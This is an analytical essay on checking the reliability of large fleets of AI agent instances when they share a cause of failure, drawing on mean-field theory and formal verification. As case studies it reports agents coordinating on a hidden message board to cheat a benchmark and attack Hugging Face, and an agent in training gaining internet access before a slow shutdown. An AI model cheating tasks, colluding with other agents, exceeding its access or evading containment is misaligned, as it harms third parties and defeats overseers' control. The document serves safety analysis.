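Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Testers were already running the flawed version, but more runs would probably not have helped because OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes contributed to the problem. If so, the same bias affected both the model and one of the measures used to test it.

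### Faults in routing and hardware

Instances can also share a flaw that is not in their weights. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping infrastructure faults lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The first, a routing error, began on 5 August, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, snowan's notes on Anthropic's account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The other two faults were a misconfiguration that corrupted output and an error in compiling code for Google's TPU chips.

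The repairs took more than two weeks. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* lists five dates, from 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the misconfiguration, to 18 September, when it finished correcting the routing on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic had closed the incident on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the day before.

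Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so two instances with identical weights may run on different machines. During the incident, a mean-field model that put all Sonnet 4 instances in one class would have violated the assumption that agents in the same state are interchangeable. An operator who knows which servers are faulty can correct the model by putting the instances on those servers in a separate class. But InfoQ reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance, so for some time nobody could have told which instances belonged in which class.

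In *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's statement that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems and that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Heavy load would have been easier to model because it depends on how many instances are busy, which a mean-field equation can represent.

The share of requests that a fault affects also determines how strongly it correlates them. Suppose that a fault is present in a fraction c of all hours, that it then hits each request separately with probability s, and that nothing else goes wrong. The formula for the covariance between two agents gives

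```
correlation between two requests in the same hour = s(1 − c) / (1 − cs)
```

If the fault is rare, the correlation is close to s. With s = 0.16 and a fault in one hour out of a hundred, it is about 0.16. For a flaw that hits every instance, s and the correlation are both 1. A second instance is therefore a fairly useful backup against a fault in one part of the infrastructure, but may not be against a flaw in the weights.

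This calculation assumes that the software routes each request separately. If it keeps sending one user's requests to the same server, a fault on that server affects all of them, and retrying helps little.

### An attack that about 700 agents joined

In the GPT-4o and Claude incidents, many instances could fail without influencing each other, but in July 2026 instances did influence each other. The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research.

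OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and intended to keep them isolated from each other. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up what became the main message board, and more than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat on the benchmark. On 11 July, this activity grew into an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 agents joined in.

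The share of agents involved depends heavily on which group we count:

| Group | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | tens of thousands | at most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Agents already active on the board when the attack began | 533 | over 90% |

The first figure is the closest to a single-agent probability for a newly launched instance, because nobody knows at launch which instances will find a message board. But it comes from one launch in which a board appeared, so the average over all launches could be much lower.

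Several assumptions of the limit theorems failed here. One agent's influence was far larger than order 1/N, since one discovery posted on the message board drew hundreds of other agents away from their work within hours. The mixing was also uneven. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

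Around the start of 12 July, a large fraction of the agents in two batches stopped at the same moment, although the batches had started at different times. METR does not know why. The runs of all the central coordinators that it had identified had ended by that morning, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply.

### Why the causes of the attack cannot be separated

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of one internal research model. Nearly all of them, perhaps all, had tasks from the same benchmark, and they could read each other's messages. Each of these facts could explain why so many behaved alike.

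Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, which suggests a disposition in the weights. The task probably contributed too. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. In a forum discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, one reader argues that the benchmark was itself a significant cause.

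The messages must have affected the timing, since hundreds of isolated agents would be very unlikely to turn on the same company on the same day. We know less about how much the messages raised each agent's probability of joining. The figure of over 90% comes from agents that had found the board and stayed on it, many of which were already trying to cheat. To measure the effect of the messages, we would need to compare these agents with others that had the same weights and tasks but no board.

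It is also unclear whether the model's weights affected which agents joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other 5% or so of the agents involved, but METR does not report how many agents of each model OpenAI launched. If OpenAI launched equal numbers, agents running the internal model were about 19 times as likely to join. If Sol made up about 5% of the agents launched, agents running either model were equally likely to join. The investigators could not run the missing comparisons because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident and restricted access to it.

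Even a full set of comparisons might not let us attribute a fixed share of the failures to each cause, because the effect of a message can depend on the weights that process it. In Vaid's controlled experiments, a planted cheat had a large effect on some models and none on another.

OpenAI's agents are not the only ones to have done this. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

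### A stop order as a fleet-wide jump

Operators can also cause a fleet-wide jump on purpose, by using a central system to stop every instance at once.

On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training gained limited access to the internet. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later, according to the 日本時事新聞 report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Stopping the job took about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes this as a failure of the kill switch. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

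The safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, include a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system is connected to every job that generates output from a research model. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The 35-second figure does not apply to the instances that customers use. Withdrawing the GPT-4o update took a day, partly because OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT running while it replaced the weights.

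The July message board allows a rough estimate of how much a faster stop would limit growth. If the number of agents rose from one to 50 in four hours, it doubled about every 43 minutes. At that pace, it would grow more than elevenfold in two and a half hours but by only 1% in 35 seconds. It would grow by about a third in the 18 minutes that passed in September before a person began to check. With a fast stop, most of the remaining growth happens before anyone decides to use it. In July the delay before that decision was much longer because OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports.

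A model of a fleet with a stop order has to include the order as a shared event. If an alert about one agent can trigger the order, its timing stays random however large the fleet is. The order makes an instance less likely to join an attack within 24 hours, but it also makes the instance less likely to finish its task within 8 hours, and it does so for all the instances at once. OpenAI designed Control Room to halt model output if Control Room itself goes down. This is a cautious choice for research models, but it makes an outage of the safety system a new shared cause of unfinished work.

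### What incident reports cannot show

Public accounts are a biased sample of failures. Suppose that 1,000 instances fail separately over a month, and a bad update makes another 1,000 fail on the same afternoon. Both groups of failures do equal damage, but only the update is likely to lead to a public report. A collection of incidents will therefore tend to overstate the proportion of failures that have a shared cause. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a mild shared fault can look like ordinary variation, as the faults in Claude's infrastructure did at first.

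The totals are often uncertain or missing. Before METR's investigation, the public estimate was that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). One of the investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had expected a single initial agent or some kind of planned multi-agent test. The newer figures also have limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, which excluded message boards from May and further break-ins after 13 July. There was so much text that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to analyse it, although GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. METR warns that these agents probably made errors that it did not catch.

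None of these events had a control group. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes to GPT-4o combined to cause the sycophancy. This is plausible, but testing it would require retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time.

To estimate how often shared failures happen, an operator also needs to know how often they could have happened but did not. Unusually, OpenAI gave such a number in its account of the GPT-4o update. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the April update was one of the five and the only flawed one, the estimated probability of a flaw is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%. In the earlier example of a fleet with a hidden flaw, the verdict changed when the probability of a flaw passed 7.9%. That threshold lies inside the interval, so a record of five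 updates would be too short to decide the verdict.

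## Methods of checking that allow for a shared cause

An operator seldom knows the probability of a hidden flaw well enough to decide whether an instance passes the check. Several methods work with what the operator does know, which may be a rough probability, a range for a rate, or the network's weights.

### Checking by scenario

A scenario is one possible value of the shared cause, such as "this release has the flaw". Once we fix the scenario, nothing that the instances share is left to chance, and the limit theorems apply again. The operator runs the single-agent check of Bortolussi and Hillston once for each scenario and weights the results by the scenarios' probabilities:

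```
P(agent shows the behaviour) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_m p_m
```

This is how the fleet with the hidden flaw got its single-agent probability of 16.5%. If the question is about the release in use, the operator instead adds up the weights of the scenarios in which the formula is true. A nested formula needs a complete check in each scenario, because its inner parts can switch between true and false at different times in different scenarios. For example, a clean instance's risk of turning faulty within 24 hours reaches 15% after 5.5 hours in a normal release, but is above 15% from the start in a flawed one.

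Each scenario needs its own mean-field check, which took Bortolussi and Hillston 0.05 seconds for the worm model. At that speed, checking all 1,024 combinations of ten possible causes, each present or absent, would take under a minute. Thirty such causes would take more than a year and a half.

With that many combinations, the operator can check a random sample. *Sampling-Based Verification of CTMCs with Uncertain Rates* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this for ordinary Markov chains. It puts a probability distribution on the chain's parameters. One parameter may appear in several rates, and a shared cause would be represented by such a parameter. Each random draw gives a chain with known rates that standard tools can check. From a finite number of draws, the method calculates a region that should contain the result for a further draw, at a confidence level the user chooses. *Scenario-Based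 Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) derives a bound on the probability that a random draw satisfies a temporal-logic formula.

For example, if 300 independent draws all satisfy the formula, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all possible draws violate it.

### Where the weights come from

If the operator has specified a distribution for the shared cause, a computer can make 300 draws from it in seconds. The guarantee then applies to that distribution, which may be wrong. *Scenario Approach for Parametric Markov Models* (2023) describes related work in which the distribution may be unknown, but draws from it are still required. If the cause is a hidden flaw in the weights, each release of the model provides only one draw.

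A million runs of one release therefore count as a single draw. To be 95% confident that the probability of a flaw is below 7.9%, the level at which the verdict changes, an operator would need about 37 releases in a row without a flaw. At the pace of OpenAI's major GPT-4o updates, about five a year, that would take more than seven years. The training process would change in the meantime, so the early releases would be weak evidence about the later ones.

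Causes that recur often are easier to weight. If a shared tool failed 18 times in 9,000 hours, the estimated rate is 0.002 per hour, with a standard error of about a quarter of that. For a rare flaw, the operator has to rely on judgement, and the most useful result may be the critical weight, because arguing about whether the flaw's probability is above or below 7.9% is easier than defending an exact figure.

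A cause that can take any value in a range may also have a critical value. In the fleet, a larger b always makes a fault more likely, and the probability of a fault within 24 hours reaches 15% when b is about 0.132. The operator then needs only the probability that a release's b is above 0.132.

### When the shared event can come at any time

A fleet-wide jump can happen at any moment, so its scenarios form a continuum and the sum becomes an integral. Suppose that a shared event strikes at rate λ and turns a tenth of the clean instances faulty. Let p₀ be the single-agent probability if no event occurs within time T, and let p(s) be the probability if exactly one occurs, at time s. Then

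```
P = e^(−λT) p₀ + ∫₀ᵀ λ e^(−λT) p(s) ds + R
```

The factor λe^(−λT) is the probability density of an event at time s and no other event before T. The remainder R covers the cases with two or more events.

To find p(s), a program solves the fluid equation up to time s, moves a tenth of the clean fraction to the faulty state, and continues from there. In the agent's own chain, a clean agent moves to the faulty state at the same moment with probability 10%, its chance of being among those hit.

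With λ = 0.002 per hour and T = 24, there is no event on 95.3% of days and exactly one on 4.6%. In the fleet, p₀ is 9.2%. The value of p(s) falls from 58% for an event at launch to 18% for one at the end of the day, and averages 34.5%. The first two terms add up to 10.4%. The probability of two or more events is 0.11%, so R adds at most 0.11 percentage points. The formula with the threshold of 0.15 is therefore true.

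When events are more frequent, the calculation needs double and triple integrals. At 0.02 per hour, for example, the probability of two or more events in a day is about 8%. It is then easier to draw the jump times at random, solve the fluid equation between jumps and average over many draws. This simulates the hybrid limit, in which a population follows a differential equation between random jumps. Bortolussi, Gast and colleagues (2015), in *A framework for hybrid limits under uncertainty*, note that such limits are usually faster to simulate than the full population, which Bortolussi gives as their main advantage.

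The fluid approximation needs a correction when a trigger depends on the last few agents. Bortolussi and colleagues consider N individuals who each die at rate 1. In the fluid solution, the living fraction is e^(−t), so half are dead after about 0.69 units of time. This fraction never reaches zero, but a real population dies out after a time close to the natural logarithm of N, which is about 11.5 units for 100,000 individuals. The correction is to find when the fluid solution reaches 1/N instead of 0. A modeller would need this for a shutdown that happens when the last clean instance is gone.

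### Worst-case bounds without probabilities

Sometimes an operator can give a range for a rate but no probabilities within it. For such cases, Bortolussi and Gast (2016), in *Mean Field Approximation of Uncertain Stochastic Models*, call a model uncertain if the parameter is constant but unknown, and imprecise if the parameter can vary over time in any way within its range, even depending on the population's entire history.

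An imprecise model has no single drift. Its limit is a differential inclusion, which requires only that the rate of change belong to a set:

```
dx/dt ∈ { F(x, θ) : θ in its range }
```

Formally, the set also contains all averages of these drifts. The inclusion has a different solution for each way θ could vary. Bortolussi and Gast prove that the occupancy measure converges to the set of these solutions as N grows. An operator can therefore use the highest and lowest solutions to bound the behaviour of a large population.

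In the fleet, increasing b at any moment can only increase the number of faults, so the extremes occur when b stays at one end of its range. If b may vary between 0.1 and 0.3, the faulty fraction after a day lies between 9.2% and 82%. The worst-case check passes only if the upper end of the range is below 0.132.

For other populations, a varying parameter can do more harm than any constant one. Bortolussi and Gast's main example is an infection with temporary immunity. Susceptible nodes catch it from outside at rate 0.1 and from infected nodes at rate θ times the infected fraction, with θ between 1 and 10. Infected nodes recover at rate 5, and recovered nodes lose their immunity at rate 1. To maximise the infected fraction at time 3, θ has to stay at its minimum until time 2.25 and then switch to its maximum. While θ is low, more nodes become susceptible, and the infection spreads through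 them quickly once θ rises.

At a constant θ of 10, the equation settles at about 9% infected. If θ instead stays at 1 until the population has settled and then rises to 10, the infected fraction briefly reaches about 18%. An operator who checked only constant values would miss this peak. The same could happen in a fleet where repaired instances resist a fault for a while and a shared condition makes the fault spread more easily at some times than at others.

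Bortolussi and Gast's second example is closer to a server that many instances share. Two types of application send jobs to one machine, at rates known only within a range. If an idle application sends its next job after a single exponentially distributed wait, constant and varying rates give the same bounds on the queues. But if it first needs a random time to become active, a varying rate can produce a longer queue than the highest constant rate does. They also tuned the machine for the worst case, and found that the longest possible total queue was shortest when one type of job had nine times the weight of the other.

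There are two ways to compute the bounds. The first, a differential hull, is a pair of ordinary differential equations whose solutions stay above and below every solution of the model. It takes little computation but can be very loose. In the infection model it was quite accurate for θ between 1 and 2, but for θ between 1 and 6 it gave only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the infected fraction from time 4 onwards. The second method treats θ as a control and uses Pontryagin's principle, a set of conditions from control theory, to search for the course of θ over time that maximises or minimises the quantity of interest. A program alternates between solving one equation forwards in time and another backwards until the results stop changing.

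Bortolussi and Gast describe this second method as exact. Tschaikowski (2017), in *Over-Approximation of Fluid Models*, calls the method's results heuristic estimates, because the standard form of Pontryagin's principle gives conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for the true extreme. Tschaikowski's caution seems right for a safety check, because if the program stops at a solution that is not the worst, the operator gets a bound that is too low.

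The theorem is also a limit theorem, so it gives no minimum population size. Bortolussi and Gast simulated the infection model with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes while θ swung back and forth or jumped at random. With 1,000 nodes or more, the population stayed essentially inside the predicted long-run region.

### Bounds for a single agent

Bounds on the population do not automatically bound what one agent does. Tschaikowski's method connects the two by using a fact from the mean-field check: the state probabilities of one agent obey the same equation as the fractions of the population, if both start from the same values. It works as follows:

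1. Solve the fluid equation with the best estimates of the rates. This is the nominal solution.
2. Guess a bound ε on how far the real fractions can stray from it.
3. Consider one agent whose rates depend on fractions anywhere within that distance, and on parameters anywhere within their ranges. Calculate how far its state probabilities can stray from the nominal ones.
4. If the answer is no larger than ε, the guess was a valid bound. Otherwise, use the answer as the next guess and repeat.

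The third step is much easier than the original problem because the fractions are now an outside input, which makes the agent's equations linear. For such equations, Tschaikowski proves a stronger version of Pontryagin's principle that guarantees the true extreme, provided that each uncertain quantity affects only one of the agent's transitions. If a quantity affects several transitions, the method treats it as a separate quantity in each, so the bound remains valid but becomes looser. This matters for shared causes, which typically affect several transitions.

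Tschaikowski compared a prototype with CORA, an established tool for bounding differential equations. The test was an infection model with several classes of people. The rates were 1, 2 and 3, each uncertain by up to 0.03, and the starting amounts in the states were between 1 and about 5:

| States | Uncertain rates | CORA: time | CORA: bound on deviation | Tschaikowski: time | Tschaikowski: bound on deviation |
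|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | under 1 minute | 0.187 | 2 minutes | 0.158 |
| 9 | 15 | 1 minute | 0.296 | 8 minutes | 0.109 |
| 18 | 48 | 5 minutes | 0.694 | 19 minutes | 0.091 |
| 30 | 120 | out of memory | none | 61 minutes | 0.091 |

The prototype used an ordinary numerical solver without guaranteed error limits, so these bounds are not yet formally proved. The uncertainties were also small, between 1% and 3% of each rate. The method gives no bound if the possible deviation grows as large as the nominal value. That would happen in the fleet if b were nominally 0.2 but could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. After 18 hours the faulty fraction would be 15% at b = 0.2 and 43% at b = 0.3, a deviation of 28 percentage points, which is larger than the nominal 15%. So the method suits small measurement errors better than a flaw that triples a rate.

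Erreygers and De Bock (2017), in *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, consider a single chain whose rates lie within given intervals and may vary over time. They compute the lowest and highest possible probability of an event, with a guaranteed limit on the numerical error. In one of their examples, a healthy person falls ill at a rate between 1/52 and 3/52, and a sick person recovers at a rate between 1/2 and 2. Someone who is healthy now then has a probability between 0.8% and 4.4% of being sick one unit of time later. The calculation used 8,000 steps, took about 0.03 seconds and guaranteed an error below 0.001.

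An operator could bound the occupancy measure, turn those bounds into intervals for one agent's rates and then apply this method. The intervals have to closely track how the rates change over time. If b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, an instance's fault rate is always between 0.001 and 0.247 per hour. Using that one interval for the whole day gives a probability between 2.4% and 99.7%, which is too wide a range to be useful.

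### Verifying the network itself

The methods so far describe an agent by its rates. Another line of work uses no probabilities and checks the neural network that makes the agent's decisions. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) does this for any number of agents built from one template. In the template, a neural network turns the agent's situation into a percept, and ordinary program rules determine which actions that percept allows. All agents act at the same time. What happens to an agent depends on its own action, the environment and which actions the agents performed, but not on how many agents performed each action.

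Properties are formulas in a bounded temporal logic with two main operators. `AXᵏ φ` means that φ holds after k steps whatever the agents do, and `EXᵏ φ` means that φ holds after k steps in at least one possible course of events. A formula can also refer to "any two agents" or "any three agents".

Kouvaros and colleagues cover all population sizes at once by keeping the m agents that the formula mentions and replacing all the others with one abstract agent. Its state is the set of template states that at least one of the replaced agents occupies. This discards how many agents are in each state but keeps everything that can affect the m agents. A property about every possible course of events holds for every population size exactly when it holds in both the abstract system and the system with only m agents. For a property about some possible course of events, checking populations up to a certain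 finite size is enough.

Their test case is a colony that needs guarding. Agents start with three health points and can have at most four. Guarding costs two points and resting restores one, but if nobody guards, everyone loses three. A network with two hidden layers of four neurons takes an agent's health as input and determines whether it volunteers. The check showed that in a colony of two, both agents can be alive after two steps, but not after three, four or five. With three or more agents, two can survive for five steps. No colony is guaranteed to be safe, because all the volunteers may choose to rest in the first step and lose all their health.

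This approach doesn't assume independence. The same network drives every copy, so any flaw in it is present in all of them, and the check includes cases where they all fail together. But the logic can't express "with probability below 0.15". A language model that draws its output at random gives some probability to almost any text, so "no instance ever exposes personal data" would be false for nearly every fleet. The agents also can't react to how many others have a fault, so the model can't represent a fault that spreads faster when more instances have it.

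Computing time is a further obstacle. The check took 0.09 seconds for two agents and two steps, but hit the one-hour limit for six agents and four steps. The abstract system avoids the extra computing time that larger populations require, but not the extra time for longer horizons, and checking it also reached the limit in some cases.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extend such checks to networks with memory and to properties without a time limit. They prove that checking properties without a time limit is undecidable in general, so their program sometimes returns "unknown". The number of agents is fixed. In one task, they tried to prove that a controller keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. Each check took less than 12 seconds for a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units. For a network with a single layer of 32 units,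 two of the four checks reached the limit of 10,000 seconds. These networks have a few dozen units, while language models have billions of parameters, so the method can't yet check the instances in a real fleet. It might suit a small network that routes requests to those instances.

### Simulating the fleet with its shared cause

A joint simulation draws the shared cause first, then runs the whole population under it, and repeats both steps many times. It needs a distribution for the cause and a program for the agents, but few other assumptions. It still works when agents mix unevenly, when the fleet is small, or when one agent coordinates thousands of others. The same runs also give an estimate of how often two given instances fail together.

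The precision depends on how many times the program draws the cause. In the fleet with the hidden flaw, the faulty fraction varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. The operator needs about 850 simulated fleets to separate the true 16.5% from the 15% threshold by two standard errors.

Simulating each scenario separately takes far fewer runs than leaving the shared cause to chance. In a normal release of 100,000 instances, the faulty fraction varies by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a few runs with the flaw and a few without it are enough. The operator then weights each scenario's result by its probability. This saves the most runs when the cause is rare. If a cause is present in one run in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A programmer can instead switch it on and weight the result by 0.0001.

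The agents in a simulation could be real instances of a language model, as in Vaid's experiments on cheating. The operator then doesn't have to guess their rates, but every run uses the same weights, so all the runs together again provide only one sample of any flaw in those weights.

### The cause that nobody listed

Damage may still come from a shared cause that nobody thought of. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy when it released the flawed version of GPT-4o, so sycophancy would probably not have been on a list of scenarios either.

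A scenario check can include an entry for "something else", with the most pessimistic outcome. Suppose that an unlisted cause acts with probability u and makes every instance faulty. For a fleet known to have b = 0.1, the single-agent probability is then at most

```
(1 − u) × 0.0925 + u
```

This stays below 0.15 as long as u is below about 6.3%. The operator has to defend a limit on u but doesn't have to name the cause. A record of past surprises helps somewhat, but it takes about 46 comparable periods without a surprise to be 95% confident that u is below 6.3%, and past periods may not be comparable if the model is new or an old model is put to a new use.

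Worst-case bounds handle some unlisted causes better. A differential inclusion covers any cause that keeps the rates within their ranges, such as a change in traffic, a strange prompt or an adversary who watches the fleet and reacts. It doesn't cover a fleet-wide jump, because Bortolussi and Gast assume that individual changes become small as the population grows. It also doesn't cover a new kind of transition. Before OpenAI's agents built their message board in July 2026, a model of that fleet would have had a rate of influence of zero, and any narrow range around zero would have been wrong.

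Verifying the network covers flaws that nobody has noticed, because it examines the actual weights. But someone has to write down the property that such a flaw would violate. The result applies only to those weights and to the environment as modelled, so an update requires a new check.

A simulation contains only the causes that its programmer included. But one that uses real instances can expose an unknown flaw in their weights if someone measures the behaviour that the flaw affects.

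After launch, the operator can use the mean-field prediction as an alarm. In a normal release of 100,000 instances, the faulty fraction after 12 hours should be 2.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 percentage points. If the operator observes 4%, chance is not a credible explanation. Either the rates are wrong or the instances share a cause that the model omits. The operator can then stop the fleet or repeat the check with new rates before most of the damage is done. This works for detectable faults that build up over hours, but a jump that hits every instance at once gives no such warning.
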